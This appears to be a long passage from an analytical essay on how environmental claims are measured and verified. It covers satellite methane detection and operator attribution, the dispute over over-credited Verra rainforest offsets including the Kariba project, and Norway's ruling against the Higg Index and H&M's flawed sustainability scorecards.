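Most satellite images of plumes are snapshots. On 22 April 2026 Tanager-1 detected a methane plume in Eddy County, New Mexico, with an estimated rate of 5.4 tonnes an hour. At that rate, the release would total 5.4 tonnes if it lasted an hour and about 47,000 tonnes if it lasted a year. Analysts can't tell from the image alone how long it lasted, so they need repeated passes or evidence from the ground. In the New Mexico study, thermal-camera footage suggested longer-running emissions at only 6 of the 121 facilities.

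Coverage is also uneven. Clouds block the view. Water reflects too little light for the usual method, which is one reason MethaneSAT's results leave out Qatar, a leading gas exporter whose fields are mostly offshore. Changes in coverage can also look like changes in emissions. If twice as many satellites pass over a company's sites next year, its recorded plumes may double even if its emissions stay the same. Schmeisser and Gordon (2026), in *The More We Look, the More We Find*, expect estimates of global methane emissions to rise as Tanager-2 adds more observations.

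### Finding out whose leak it is

An image can show where a plume starts, but not who owns the equipment there. In September 2026 UCLA Law published *Methane Made in America*, a report on fifteen of the highest-emitting sites in the three big American oil and gas basins. The Eddy County site was second on its main list, averaging 1.55 tonnes an hour. UCLA Law first named Delaware Basin Midstream as the site's "potentially responsible operator", but changed the entry to "undetermined" on 18 September after receiving information from the industry.

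A tip then led the team to an EPA record of a compressor station at roughly the same spot. The record gave the station's name, Ross Draw, and directions from the nearest town, but not its operator. Earthworks had listed the station as belonging to EOG Resources, a Houston oil and gas company, and two New Mexico state documents also named EOG as the operator. One of them, from January 2026, recorded a malfunction there that had vented or flared gas for 16 hours. In *New Details Revealed*, UCLA's STOP Methane Project (2026) announced on 6 October that it was now naming EOG. EOG had reported a "strong sustainability performance" for 2025 and said it had met earlier emissions targets ahead of schedule.

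The satellite data had been good enough all along, but the team lacked a public register of who operates each site. For a few weeks, a list of the country's worst emitters named a company that the team later removed. Such a mistake can be unfair to the company, and it gives other companies a reason to dismiss the list. By October the team still had not identified the operator of the sixth site, in Texas, and was asking readers for help.

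An operator has less reason to deny being the source of a methane release if being identified has no consequences. Under the EPA's super-emitter programme, certified outside groups could report large releases, and the operator then had to investigate. In October 2026 the Trump administration signalled that it planned to drop this requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026). California is keeping its own methane rules and uses satellite data to alert operators. In August, after an alert about a plume in the Midway-Sunset oil field, the operator traced the leak to a flange on top of a storage tank and repaired it the same day. Operators elsewhere, however, have ignored most alerts of this kind.

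## The investigation of rainforest carbon credits

Satellites can measure forest loss as well as methane, but the value of a rainforest carbon credit also depends on an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared without the project that sells it. In January 2023 the Guardian, the German weekly Die Zeit and the investigative journalism non-profit SourceMaterial reported on rainforest credits certified by Verra, the largest certifier. They found that more than 90 percent of the credits they had analysed were probably worthless. Verra rejected the finding, and scientists have argued ever since about how to make such estimates.

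### How a forest becomes a credit

Projects that sell credits for avoided deforestation are called REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. In Verra's example, clearing would have released 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide without the project and releases 10 tonnes with it, so the project has saved 40 tonnes and earns 40 credits. The estimate of 50 tonnes is called the baseline.

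The project's developer calculated the baseline by choosing a "reference area" that was supposed to resemble the project, measuring how fast it had lost forest in the past, and using the result to forecast losses in the project area. An accredited auditor then checked the work, and Verra decided whether to register the project. The rules gave developers a lot of discretion. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four approved methods for first-generation projects. Most let the developer choose between a historical average and several kinds of curve, and one set no defined standard for how closely the reference area had to resemble the project. Verra stresses that it issues credits only after a project has reduced deforestation, but that reduction was calculated by comparing the observed forest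 loss with a forecast baseline.

An error in the baseline can cause a proportionally larger error in the credits. Suppose a protected forest loses 100 hectares in a year and the baseline is 1,000, so the developer claims to have saved 900. If the forest would really have lost 200 hectares without protection, the project saved only 100. The baseline was five times too high, and the developer received nine times as many credits as it should have.

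Nobody in the transaction gained much by objecting to a high baseline. A higher baseline gave the developer more credits to sell, and Verra charged developers 10 cents for every credit it verified, according to SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* (2023). Verra was then approving about three-quarters of the world's carbon credits, and its sales had risen from around $7 million in 2018 to $41 million in 2021. David Antonioli, its chief executive at the time, told the journalists "there's a leap of faith" and acknowledged that models of avoided deforestation can be unreliable.

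### Earlier warnings

Auditors had warned about the problem years before. In 2008 Lucio Pedroni, a consultant, proposed what became one of Verra's most widely used methods. Kyle Holland, an auditor who reviewed it for Verra, warned that it would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and suggested a change. Verra's final version let developers use either Holland's change or the original wording. Another auditor, the Swiss firm SQS, raised concerns about a second method because its drafters wanted to treat a forest as threatened if the developer merely declared an intention to cut it down.

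Elias Ayrey, a forest scientist, gives an example of how developers could exploit such a rule. The owners of Yacumama, an eco-lodge in the Peruvian Amazon, claimed that they would clear-cut their forest if they had no income from carbon credits. Ayrey says the lodge is so remote that they could never have got the timber to market. Verra answered that carbon finance had helped the owners to run a more sustainable business.

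Ayrey had been chief scientist at Pachama, a San Francisco company that rates and sells credits. He left after a dispute over a project in Madre de Dios, Peru, where the developer was paying Brazil nut farmers to conserve forest. In 2021 the campaign group Foodwatch found that the developer had overestimated the deforestation it was preventing by a factor of eight. Ayrey noticed that the developer seemed to be redrawing the project's boundaries to leave out places where farmers had felled trees. He says Pachama kept selling the credits during a month of internal discussion. Pachama's chief executive replied that the company holds "healthy and sometimes lengthy discussions" about projects and had not sold those credits for a long time.

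Ayrey later co-founded a competing ratings company, so he has a commercial interest in criticising the market. But an auditor's report supports part of his account. Verra had told the developer not to leave out the felled areas. A few days later, the developer and the auditor decided to do nothing more, and Verra did not change the number of credits. Verra told the journalists that its warning was based on a "miscommunication".

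The forecasts also did poorly in accuracy tests. *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* (West, Alford-Jones and colleagues, 2025) cites an examination of nine projects whose developers had checked their models against past deforestation. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, the best model scored 11.7 percent and three scored below 1 percent.

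### Building a comparison forest

The warnings showed that developers could inflate baselines, but not how much they had inflated them. Thales West, who had doubted the forecasts he saw as a project auditor, led two studies to estimate the inflation. The first, from 2020, covered 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. The second, which circulated as a preprint before *Science* published it in 2023, covered 24 projects in six other countries. Both used a statistical method called synthetic control.

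The researchers start with candidate areas that have no project. In the first study these were rural properties, and in the second they were circles the size of the project, placed at random across the country. For each candidate, the researchers record how much forest it lost each year before the project began, along with features such as slope, soil, forest cover and distance to towns. They then compute a weighted mix of candidates that resembles the project area on these features and had been losing forest at a similar rate.

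Suppose the project area was losing 100 hectares of forest a year, while one candidate was losing 60 and another 160. A mix of 60 percent of the first and 40 percent of the second also loses 100. To test the mix, the researchers fit it to the early part of the record from before the project and check that it still follows the project area in the later part. If the first candidate loses 80 hectares a year after the project starts and the second loses 180, the mix loses 120. If the project area loses 90, the project has saved 30 hectares a year, whereas a developer with a baseline of 400 would have claimed 310.

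The researchers observe later forest losses in the comparison areas instead of forecasting them. If the government cracks down on illegal logging, losses should fall both there and in the project, so the developer gets no credit for the crackdown. The method's weakness is that the mix of comparison areas may match the project on everything the researchers recorded but differ in something they didn't, such as a plan to build a road.

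A third study, led by Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño at Cambridge, used a related method called matching. It compared 30-metre-wide patches of forest inside 40 projects with similar patches elsewhere in the same country.

### What the journalists calculated

After a nine-month investigation, the journalists used these researchers' data to calculate the figure that made the headlines. None of the researchers had produced that figure themselves.

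The journalists first took 29 projects from West's two studies and used the estimates of avoided deforestation to work out how many credits each project should have received. They compared this with the number it had received over the same period, according to Verra's database. The projects had received 95 million credits, of which they judged 5.5 million, or 6 percent, to be real. Only eight of the 29 had reduced emissions. The buyers included Disney, United Airlines, Samsung, Netflix and Chevron.

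A separate calculation used the Cambridge data for 32 projects, 19 of which were also in the first group. SourceMaterial reports that these projects overstated the deforestation they avoided by an average of 406 percent, and that only six did not overstate it. Taken literally, 406 percent means claiming about five hectares for every hectare saved, whereas the first calculation implies about 17 credits for every real one. Both results are bad for Verra, but they differ widely, and the headline used the worse one.

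The Conversation's *‘Worthless’ forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change* (2023) notes that the story relied heavily on research that had not yet been peer reviewed, and that Verra's chief executive stepped down soon afterwards.

### Verra's reply

Verra published a first response the same day and a longer technical review on 31 January, which it announced in *Patently unreliable* (2023). Its main objection was that West had left out local causes of deforestation. Two forests with the same slope and distance from a city may face very different dangers if cattle ranchers are moving towards only one of them. Verra argued that developers choose sites because the forest there is under acute threat, so a comparison with superficially similar forest will make a good project look useless.

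The review added that West's comparison areas probably faced little risk of deforestation. West had chosen them partly because they had lost forest at about the same rate as a ten-kilometre belt around the project. But Verra requires a project area to be fully forested at the start, so the belt around it had probably lost little forest too. Each comparison also relied on few places, two to nine in the first study and one to six in the second. Verra objected to the forest data as well. The first study used images at a resolution of 250 metres, coarser than the 100 metres Verra requires of developers, and the second used a global map of tree cover that several researchers say is unsuitable for this purpose without adjustment.

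Verra considered the Cambridge study "moderately reliable" and accused the journalists of hiding the study's disagreement with West. Among 12 Brazilian projects in both studies, West found 4 that had reduced forest loss and the Cambridge team found 11. The Cambridge team also found that projects cut deforestation by 47 percent in their first five years. But a project can halve deforestation and still sell five times too many credits if its forest was losing few trees to begin with. The disagreement was a good reason to distrust West's results for single projects, but weaker evidence that the credits were sound.

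Verra's complaints about the journalists' own arithmetic were fairer. The journalists had not published their calculations, and they gave little explanation for leaving out 7 of West's 36 projects and 8 of the 40 in the Cambridge study. Verra also said that the 406 percent figure came from comparing real savings with developers' early predictions, which usually exceed the credits Verra later issues. This objection does not apply to the 94 percent figure if, as SourceMaterial says, the journalists based it on the credits projects received.

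### The scientific rebuttal

The most detailed criticism of West's second study came in a December 2023 preprint, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for *Science* to retract the study or for West and colleagues to revise it heavily.

They began with the quality of the matches. One project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo protects dense rainforest, but three of its four comparison areas were in savanna, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The project existed to stop a logging concession covering its whole area from becoming active, but none of the comparison areas had a concession. West had also compared every Colombian project with land on the other side of the Andes, and had not used distance to roads, which one review of the research ranks as the strongest predictor of deforestation.

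Next came the validation tests. West had passed a comparison if, at the end of the test period, it differed from the project by less than 0.5 percent of the project's area, and 26 of 30 comparisons passed. Mitchard and colleagues objected that this was far too generous for quiet forests, some of which had lost less than 0.5 percent of their area in the whole period before the project. They proposed two stricter tests:

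- The largest gap between the project and its comparison during the test period must be less than 20 percent of the project's total deforestation by the end of it.
- The typical error in the test period must be less than five times the error in the years used to build the comparison.

Only 6 of the 30 comparisons passed both tests. Mitchard and colleagues chose the 20 percent threshold partly by judgement, because it seemed to keep the comparisons that looked like good matches by eye. But the results were also unstable. When they removed one filter that West had used to select candidates, seven projects switched between reducing deforestation and increasing it. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its comparison to 2,500 hectares more.

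They also found two calculation errors. West had divided the real savings by the 89.0 million credits that developers expected, but Verra had issued only 65.0 million. West had also counted some deforestation from before the projects began, which made each hectare saved appear to hold too little carbon. Correcting the second error raised the real savings from 5.4 to 6.4 million tonnes. With both corrections, the share of credits that were real rose from 6.1 percent (5.4 out of 89.0 million) to 9.8 percent (6.4 out of 65.0 million), so more than nine in ten still had no real saving behind them. The corrections apply to West's paper, not to the journalists' separate calculation.

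### How imperfect maps shrink a real saving

The remaining argument in the rebuttal could have changed the result much more. A forest map makes two kinds of mistake: it misses some deforestation, and it marks some standing forest as cleared. Call the share of real deforestation that it detects the detection rate, and the share of standing forest that it wrongly marks the false-alarm rate. If both rates are the same in the project and the comparison area, and the two areas are equal in size, then:

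measured avoided deforestation = true avoided deforestation × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate comes into it because the better-protected forest has more standing trees for the map to mark wrongly. Suppose each area covers 100,000 hectares, the comparison area loses 3,000 and the project loses 2,000, so the project has truly saved 1,000 hectares. Here is what the map would show at the two pairs of rates that Mitchard and colleagues use:

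| | Wet tropics | Drier African woodland |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.002 | 0.08 |
| Mapped loss, comparison area | 2,684 ha | 8,330 ha |
| Mapped loss, project | 1,856 ha | 8,220 ha |
| Measured saving | 828 ha | 110 ha |

The map would not show 17 percent of the saving in the wet tropics and 89 percent in dry woodland. Applying the dry-woodland rates could make almost any project appear effective. West's regional analysis had found the African projects 16 percent effective, but Mitchard and colleagues argue that they might have stopped all the deforestation they were meant to.

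However, the formula raises the overall result only from the corrected 9.8 percent to about 12 percent (9.8 divided by 0.828). The four African projects in the rebuttal's table account for only 4 percent of the credits issued, and West had found no saving at any of them, so the formula leaves their savings at zero. The rebuttal gives good reason to distrust West's findings on particular projects, especially in Africa, but much less reason to believe that Verra had issued the right number of credits.

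Mitchard and four of the other ten authors worked for Space Intelligence, a company that provides data for identifying and monitoring nature-based projects. Another author was an unpaid member of an advisory group for Verra's standard. They declared these ties and said the ties had not affected the analysis. Readers can also check their arguments, because they used West's published data.

### Testing the objections

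Verra's complaint about missing local causes is hard to answer directly, because nobody can list every local cause. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) instead asked how strong a missing cause would have to be to explain the over-crediting. Statisticians used similar reasoning in the debate over smoking, when the geneticist R. A. Fisher suggested that the same genes might predispose people to both smoking and lung cancer.

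The researchers compared claims with new estimates for 23 projects, which together had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the estimates supported. Five of the 23 had claimed too little. The strongest influence they could measure was accessibility, meaning travel time to the nearest town. An unmeasured factor as strong as accessibility would bring only five more projects up to their claims. One twice as strong would bring the total to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. An unmeasured factor could therefore in principle justify most of the projects' claims, but it would have to be about twice as strong as accessibility, and nobody has identified one.

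Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations covering 44 projects and compared them with the figures in the projects' certified reports, which avoids relying on early predictions. They also tested the objection that global forest maps miss deforestation that the developers' own maps catch. If that were true, the global maps should show less deforestation inside the projects. For 36 projects, a European Union map showed more, a median of 0.26 percent a year against the developers' 0.17 percent. Under a narrower definition of deforestation, the EU map no longer showed more, but it did not show significantly less either.

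The reference areas were a better explanation. Seventeen projects had published maps of theirs, and these areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects. One Peruvian project was on average 25.5 hours' travel from the nearest town with healthcare, while its reference area was 13.8 hours away. The developers seem to have compared safe forests with threatened ones, the opposite of the mistake Verra had said the scientists made.

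Swinfield and colleagues then replaced one part of the calculation at a time. For the 17 projects, the scientific methods gave a median of 0.18 percent of the forest saved per year, while the certified figure was 0.95 percent. Using the developers' figures for loss inside the projects raised the 0.18 to 0.20. Switching to their reference areas raised it to 0.64, and allowing for the lower deforestation on the developers' own maps reduced it to 0.35. They attributed the remaining difference between 0.35 and 0.95 to the developers' forecasts. The reference areas account for more than half of the overall gap and the forecasts for more than three-quarters, while the maps partly offset them. These shares are rough because the sample is small and the forecasts' share is what remained after the other steps.

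Five of the six evaluations shared authors with the Swinfield paper, so the synthesis was not independent of the work it reviewed. The sixth, published by Tang and colleagues in *Science* in October 2025, came from a separate team based mainly in China. According to a summary from iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the team works, they built synthetic controls for 52 projects in 14 countries. For the 48 projects with public credit data, Verra had issued up to 228 million credits by the end of 2022, of which about 35 million were likely to represent real reductions. The team estimated that 13.2 percent of the credits that could be traded were real.

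An earlier review, by Probst and colleagues (2024), *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, pooled West's two studies with the first Cambridge study and reached a higher average. The estimates compare as follows:

| Analysis | Projects | Share of the claimed benefit that was real |
|---|---|---|
| SourceMaterial and partners, from West's data | 29 | 6% |
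| West's second study, as corrected by Mitchard and colleagues | 17 | 10% |
| Probst and colleagues | 48 | 25% on average |
| Tang and colleagues | 48 | 13% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 26% |
| Swinfield and colleagues, all projects added together | 44 | 9% |
| Swinfield and colleagues, typical project | 44 | 24% |

Many projects appear in several rows, so these are not seven independent confirmations. Still, researchers using different maps and ways of choosing comparison areas all found that roughly three-quarters or more of the claimed benefit was missing.

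### Was "worthless" right?

The headline was roughly right about the total. Swinfield and colleagues found that the 44 projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supports, so about 91 percent of the claim was unsupported. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.4 to 26.5 times, but even at the low end, more than four-fifths of the claim would be unsupported.

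The investigation was wrong about most of the projects. The journalists found that only 8 of 29 reduced emissions at all, whereas Swinfield and colleagues estimate that 36 of 44 slowed deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The total is so bad largely because of a few very large sellers. Excluding the nine biggest issuers, the projects claimed about four times too much, and three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, saved more forest than they claimed. Julia Jones, who co-wrote the paper, says in University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* that "bad credits" do not necessarily mean "bad projects".

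The distinction matters a great deal for conservation, because donors who conclude that the projects did nothing may stop paying for forests that need protection. It helps the companies that bought the credits much less. If an airline uses 1,000 credits from a typical project to offset 1,000 tonnes of emissions from a flight, it has offset only about 240 tonnes, so its customers' money has done some good but the flight is not carbon neutral.

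The claim also became broader as it was reported. The journalists had analysed a non-random sample of 29 projects. The headline applied the result to Verra's rainforest credits in general, and Thai PBS World's *Most rainforest carbon offsets ‘worthless’* reported that some 90 percent of all the credits Verra offers were likely "phantom credits". Those include credits from wind farms and many other kinds of project that the investigation had not examined.

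### Kariba

Over-crediting at the Kariba project in Zimbabwe could be shown without a synthetic control. The project covered a forest about three times the size of Luxembourg on the shores of Lake Kariba. Carbon Green Investments developed it, and South Pole, a Swiss company, brought its credits to market. The estimate of the emissions it would prevent rose from 52 million tonnes in an early filing to 197 million in a later one. South Pole told the journalists in 2023 that it had first made Verra's model more cautious, but that Verra had objected and ordered it to redo the calculation. Verra declined to comment on whether it had done so.

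The New Yorker's *Hot Air* reported in October 2023 that companies including Volkswagen, Gucci, Nestlé and Delta Air Lines had paid South Pole nearly $100 million for Kariba credits. Verra said many of the details were new to it, suspended the project and opened an investigation.

Two years later Verra announced that 15.2 million of the 26.8 million credits it had issued to Kariba, or 57 percent, were excess. It had compared the developer's forecast of forest loss with the actual loss in the project's reference area, which was much lower. Carbon Green Investments challenged the finding, citing a "lack of accompanying detail", according to NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates*. The true excess could be larger. reddmonitor's *The Kariba REDD project reveals a “deep structural flaw”*, a post on a blog critical of the market, reports that South Pole's own leaked estimate of the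 excess was 27 million.

Kariba's method required developers to compare the forecast with reality periodically and make up for any excess by taking fewer credits later. But Carbon Green Investments withdrew the project from Verra's registry in 2024, so there were no later credits to reduce. Verra could only ask the developer to buy replacements from other projects and invite the owners of 4.9 million unused excess credits to cancel them. At South Pole's request, Verra cancelled the company's 2.5 million Kariba credits.

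Companies and individuals had already used the other 10.3 million. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025) estimate in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting* that replacing these would cost around $37 million, while Verra had less than $24 million in net assets. They point out that the rules reward a developer for collecting too many credits early and leaving before it has to replace them.

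In June 2026, Verra finished a second review, of allegations about trophy hunting, the project's finances and the sharing of its income with local people. The auditors found no evidence that the project had broken the rules, but Verra cautioned that they could re-examine only the evidence from their original audits, which predated the allegations. South Pole said in its *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review into Kariba* (2026) that it had applied Verra's method correctly throughout, and that the excess remained only because the developer's withdrawal had stopped the built-in correction. It also reassured past buyers. Verra's registry still lists all the used Kariba credits as valid, including the 10.3 million that Verra says it should not have issued.

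## The Higg Index, a clothing industry rating that regulators rejected

Verra earned fees from the developers whose credits it approved, but clothing companies went further and built the rating for their own products. Quartz reports that H&M, Walmart, Nike, Levi's, Patagonia and others created the Higg Index in 2011. The index is a set of tools for measuring the environmental and social effects of making clothes. The Sustainable Apparel Coalition, an industry association, maintained it with money from its roughly 250 members. In June 2022 Norway's consumer regulator found that a clothing brand had misled shoppers with figures from the index. Within two weeks the coalition suspended the index's ratings on shopping websites worldwide.

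### From a fibre to a score

The Materials Sustainability Index (MSI) was the part of the Higg Index that covered fabrics. It relied on life-cycle assessments, which add up the resources and pollution involved in making something. For cotton, researchers count the water, fertiliser, fuel and electricity that go into each kilogram, on the farm and in the mills. They convert these into totals such as litres of water or kilograms of carbon dioxide.

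The Norwegian Consumer Authority's *Guidance to the Sustainable Apparel Coalition* describes the version of the Higg Index for shoppers. That version covered global warming, fossil fuels, water use and water pollution. It counted impacts only up to the point where the fabric was ready to sew ("cradle to gate"), and all its figures were global averages. The coalition let brands compare a "preferred" material only with its conventional version, such as organic cotton with ordinary cotton, or recycled polyester with new polyester.

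For a garment of mixed fibres, the calculation covered the whole blend. Suppose, with invented figures, that a kilogram of fabric takes this much water:

| Fibre | Conventional | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2,000 litres | 1,000 litres (organic) |
| Polyester | 100 litres | 50 litres (recycled) |

A kilogram of fabric made of 60 percent organic cotton and 40 percent recycled polyester takes 620 litres of water. The same blend of conventional fibres takes 1,240 litres, so the label would show 50 percent less water. Labels for a pure organic cotton shirt and a pure recycled polyester shirt would also each show 50 percent less, although the cotton shirt took 20 times as much water as the polyester one. The coalition's rules did not allow brands to compare cotton with polyester, but a shopper could easily do so by looking at two scorecards on one website.

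### Norrøna's T-shirt

The coalition launched its labels for shoppers in 2021 and wanted all its members to publish ratings by 2025, according to The Business of Fashion. Norrøna, a Norwegian outdoor brand, was one of the first to use them. Its website compared organic cotton T-shirts with equivalent shirts in conventional cotton. Friends of the Earth Norway complained to the Norwegian Consumer Authority, which asked Norrøna for its evidence in February 2022. The coalition had to help Norrøna answer, because the claim was based on the coalition's evidence.

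The authority found four problems. The first was that the numbers compared average organic cotton with average conventional cotton. Nobody had measured the farm or the mill behind this particular T-shirt, but a shopper who saw the numbers on the product page would naturally take them as facts about the shirt.

The averages were also a poor guide to the effect of switching to organic farming. texfash's *Higg MSI Stands Discredited; Norway Rules Against Norrøna, Warns H&M* quotes the authority's letter to Norrøna, which said that, as far as the authority understood, organic cotton appeared to need much less water mainly because organic farms tend to be in rainier places. A farm in a dry district that goes organic may still need just as much irrigation, but its cotton now gets credit for rain that falls on organic farms elsewhere. Developers of forest carbon projects made a similar mistake when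 they compared remote forests with accessible ones.

The second problem was that the data on organic and conventional cotton were past their period of validity, and the coalition could not show that they were still fit for use. The third was that the coalition had compared two studies that were unsuitable for comparison, a 2014 assessment of organic cotton and a 2012 assessment of conventional cotton. The organic study states that no formal comparison is intended and that a proper one would need more work, including an analysis of the uncertainties.

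Finally, the label left out other relevant impacts. The authority gave the example of emissions from manure, which organic farmers often use instead of synthetic fertiliser. Counting those emissions could have changed how organic cotton compared with conventional cotton.

### Why the regulator could act

Norway's marketing law follows the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which a company must be able to support its claims with evidence when a regulator asks. The authority therefore did not have to prove that the organic T-shirt was no better than an ordinary one. A factually correct claim can also be misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer. Ecotextile News reports that the authority called Norrøna's claims "likely to be false and untruthful".

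On 14 June 2022 the authority told Norrøna to change or remove the marketing by 14 August. It gave H&M, which was also using the index, until 1 September to make its own marketing comply. In a third letter, *Misleading marketing of organic cotton garments using Higg MSI data* (2022), the Norwegian Consumer Authority warned the coalition that it could be liable as an accessory. If the authority found similar breaches after 1 September, it would consider financial sanctions against the coalition as well. This warning mattered more than the order to Norrøna, which affected only one brand, because the coalition could stop hundreds of companies from using the labels.

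The authority could order a halt only in Norway. But it pointed out that the same directive applied across the European Economic Area, so marketing that broke the law in Norway would presumably break it elsewhere. It objected to the use of the index in advertising but said companies could keep using it to choose materials.

### Objections from other critics

Other critics had attacked the index for years, mostly over synthetic fabrics. The MSI stopped at the finished fabric, so it left out the tiny plastic fibres that polyester sheds in the wash and what happens to clothes after people throw them away. Fibershed's *Why You Should Be Paying Attention to What’s Happening with the Higg* (2022) argues that this gave synthetics a built-in advantage, since natural fibres can biodegrade.

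Critics also questioned whether the data were representative. McGraw Hill's *Fashion Brands Receive Criticism for Depending on Plastic* (2022) notes that most polyester comes from Asia, and that the index did not properly reflect the region's less efficient energy grids and weaker environmental laws. Silk's poor rating came from a study of farms in India that was not intended to represent world production. Outsiders could not easily check the data, because some of it was available only to companies that paid a fee.

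Many of these critics had something to gain. Fibershed promotes natural fibres, and lobby groups for wool, silk and leather were among the index's most persistent opponents. The Natural Fibers Alliance called for the index's suspension a day after the Norwegian announcement, according to texfash's *SAC Pauses Higg MSI, Announces Third Party Review*. But members of the coalition behind the index also had something to gain. Brett Mathews, editor of the trade publication Apparel Insider, told McGraw Hill that many of them were fast-fashion brands that mainly used polyester, so a good polyester score suited them.

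It is less clear that brands used the index to pass off plastic as greener than natural fibres. Sarah Kent, The Business of Fashion's sustainability correspondent, doubted it because most marketing for supposedly green clothes that were largely plastic contained no data. The Norwegian case compared cotton with cotton, so it doesn't settle the question, and its conclusions don't depend on whether the natural-fibre lobby is right about polyester.

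### Quartz and the missing minus signs

Norrøna had correctly displayed the figures that Norway objected to, but on 28 June 2022 the business news site Quartz reported that H&M had displayed some of its figures wrongly. H&M's website rated clothes from "baseline" to 3 and gave percentages for each environmental impact. According to The Irish Times' *Fashion brands pause use of sustainability index tool over greenwashing claims* (2022), 655 garments were rated.

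Higg had its own website, so anyone could compare its figures with H&M's. A later lawsuit's *Class Action Complaint* (2022) reproduces one comparison. According to H&M's page, a garment took 30 percent less water than conventional materials, but according to Higg's, it took 31 percent more.

In the index, a positive score meant a saving and a negative score meant extra use. Quartz found that H&M's website ignored the minus signs, so a dress with a water score of −20 percent appeared to save 20 percent. This error could only make H&M look better, because it changed only the scores of clothes that were worse than average.

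FashionUnited's *H&M 'greenwashed' its sustainability scores, says investigation* reports that Quartz found errors in more than 100 scorecards for women's clothes. If these were among the 655 garments, at least 15 percent of the ratings were wrong. Quartz also said that more than half of the scorecards presented a garment as better for the environment when it was no more sustainable than comparable clothes. That claim depends on which clothes are judged comparable, so it is easier to dispute than a missing minus sign.

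H&M told Just Style that it had come across "a couple of irregularities" while removing the scorecards, and blamed technical issues and human error. A coding mistake would explain the reversed signs, and Quartz's findings do not show that anyone at H&M reversed them on purpose. H&M also said that having a scorecard did not mean a garment had a lower impact than clothes without one. That is hard to reconcile with H&M's own scale, on which ratings of 1 to 3 meant materials with lower impacts.

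H&M could have restored the minus signs quickly, but the corrected figures would still have been global averages from studies that the Norwegian authority considered inadequate. Quartz could find the copying errors because the correct scores were public. Exposing weaknesses in the scores themselves required a regulator that could demand the underlying evidence, and researchers who had already criticised it.

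### The suspension and the review

The coalition suspended the labels on 27 June, the day before Quartz published. H&M said it was taking down its scorecards because of the suspension, while FashionUnited reports that H&M removed them after Quartz shared its findings. The two events happened within days of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Amazon also removed its Higg labels.

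H&M defended the MSI as the most developed method available across the industry, and called it a starting point. The coalition acknowledged that it needed better data and asked regulators for advice. Later that year the Norwegian authority and its Dutch counterpart, the ACM, published non-binding joint guidance. They called for an independent review of the data and told the coalition not to base consumer claims on datasets that scientists seriously disputed. They said labels would have to make clear that the figures were global averages, covered only some impacts and compared a material only with its conventional version. They recognised that so many explanations could overwhelm shoppers and recommended conveying much of this through the label's design, though it is doubtful that such a label would still help sell clothes.

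The coalition hired the accounting firm KPMG to run the review, which appeared in 2023. KPMG consulted ten experts and concluded that the MSI "could be prone to misinterpretation" if companies used it alone, The Business of Fashion reports. KPMG recommended expanding the tools for companies from five categories of impact towards the 16 in a planned EU method. The experts disagreed on many points, and Jeremy Lardeau, the coalition's vice president for the index, said the coalition could not carry out every recommendation immediately.

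### How honest data can produce a bad measure

Even if everyone in the Norrøna case acted honestly, the researchers measured their cotton farms accurately, and the coalition and Norrøna reproduced the results correctly, the claim about the T-shirt would still be unsupported, because each step dropped a caveat. The coalition used the study for a formal comparison, although the researchers had warned that it was not one. Norrøna then showed shoppers the coalition's figures, which the coalition knew were averages, beside a single shirt.

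Building a measure also involves choices with several defensible answers, such as which impacts to count, where to stop counting and which study to trust. Companies that pay for the measure know which answers suit them, and they can influence the result without falsifying anything. A brand whose main fabric scores well in an old study has little reason to pay for a new one. Producers often commission the life-cycle studies of their own materials, so this bias can enter before the data reach the index, and it can favour wool as easily as polyester.

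In 2019 the coalition spun off a for-profit company, Higg Inc., to host the index. Higg Inc. said in 2022 that it could not afford new data gathering itself, although it had raised $50 million that year to expand into other industries.

None of this proves that members deliberately steered the index. An industry also has a legitimate role in building such a measure, because much of the data can come only from its factories. But companies have a conflict of interest when they also choose the method, pay for its upkeep and restrict access to the evidence. AI companies that propose measures for their own models have a similar conflict.

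### The American lawsuits

American courts were more forgiving. In April 2022, two months before the Norwegian finding, a federal judge in New York dismissed a customer's suit against the shoe company Allbirds, which had used the MSI in its environmental claims. The law firm Linklaters quotes the judge as accepting that there "may well be room for improvement in the Higg MSI". But the judge found that the customer had criticised the method without showing that Allbirds had described it falsely, and that relying on an imperfect standard was not in itself deceptive.

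H&M benefited from the index in a Missouri case. Abraham Lizama had bought a sweater from H&M's "Conscious Choice" range and argued that recycled polyester was not a "more sustainable" material, as H&M called it. Judge Rodney Sippel dismissed the case in May 2023. He wrote in his *Memorandum and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2023) that the relevant comparison was between recycled and new polyester, and that H&M had given customers plenty of information about it. One of his examples was an H&M report that cited the MSI for recycled polyester's lower carbon footprint. Lizama had not disputed that recycled polyester was better than new polyester, so the judge had no reason to examine the data behind the index.

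The suit over H&M's scorecards looked stronger because the scores contradicted their own source. Chelsea Commodore, a customer in New York, filed it in July 2022, relying heavily on Quartz's investigation. She and a second plaintiff dropped it in December 2023 on terms that bar them from bringing the same claims again. The Fashion Law's *Plaintiffs Drop Lawsuit Over H&M’s “Misleading” Sustainability Scorecards* (2023) describes this as an apparent settlement. As a result, no American court decided whether the reversed scores had misled anyone.

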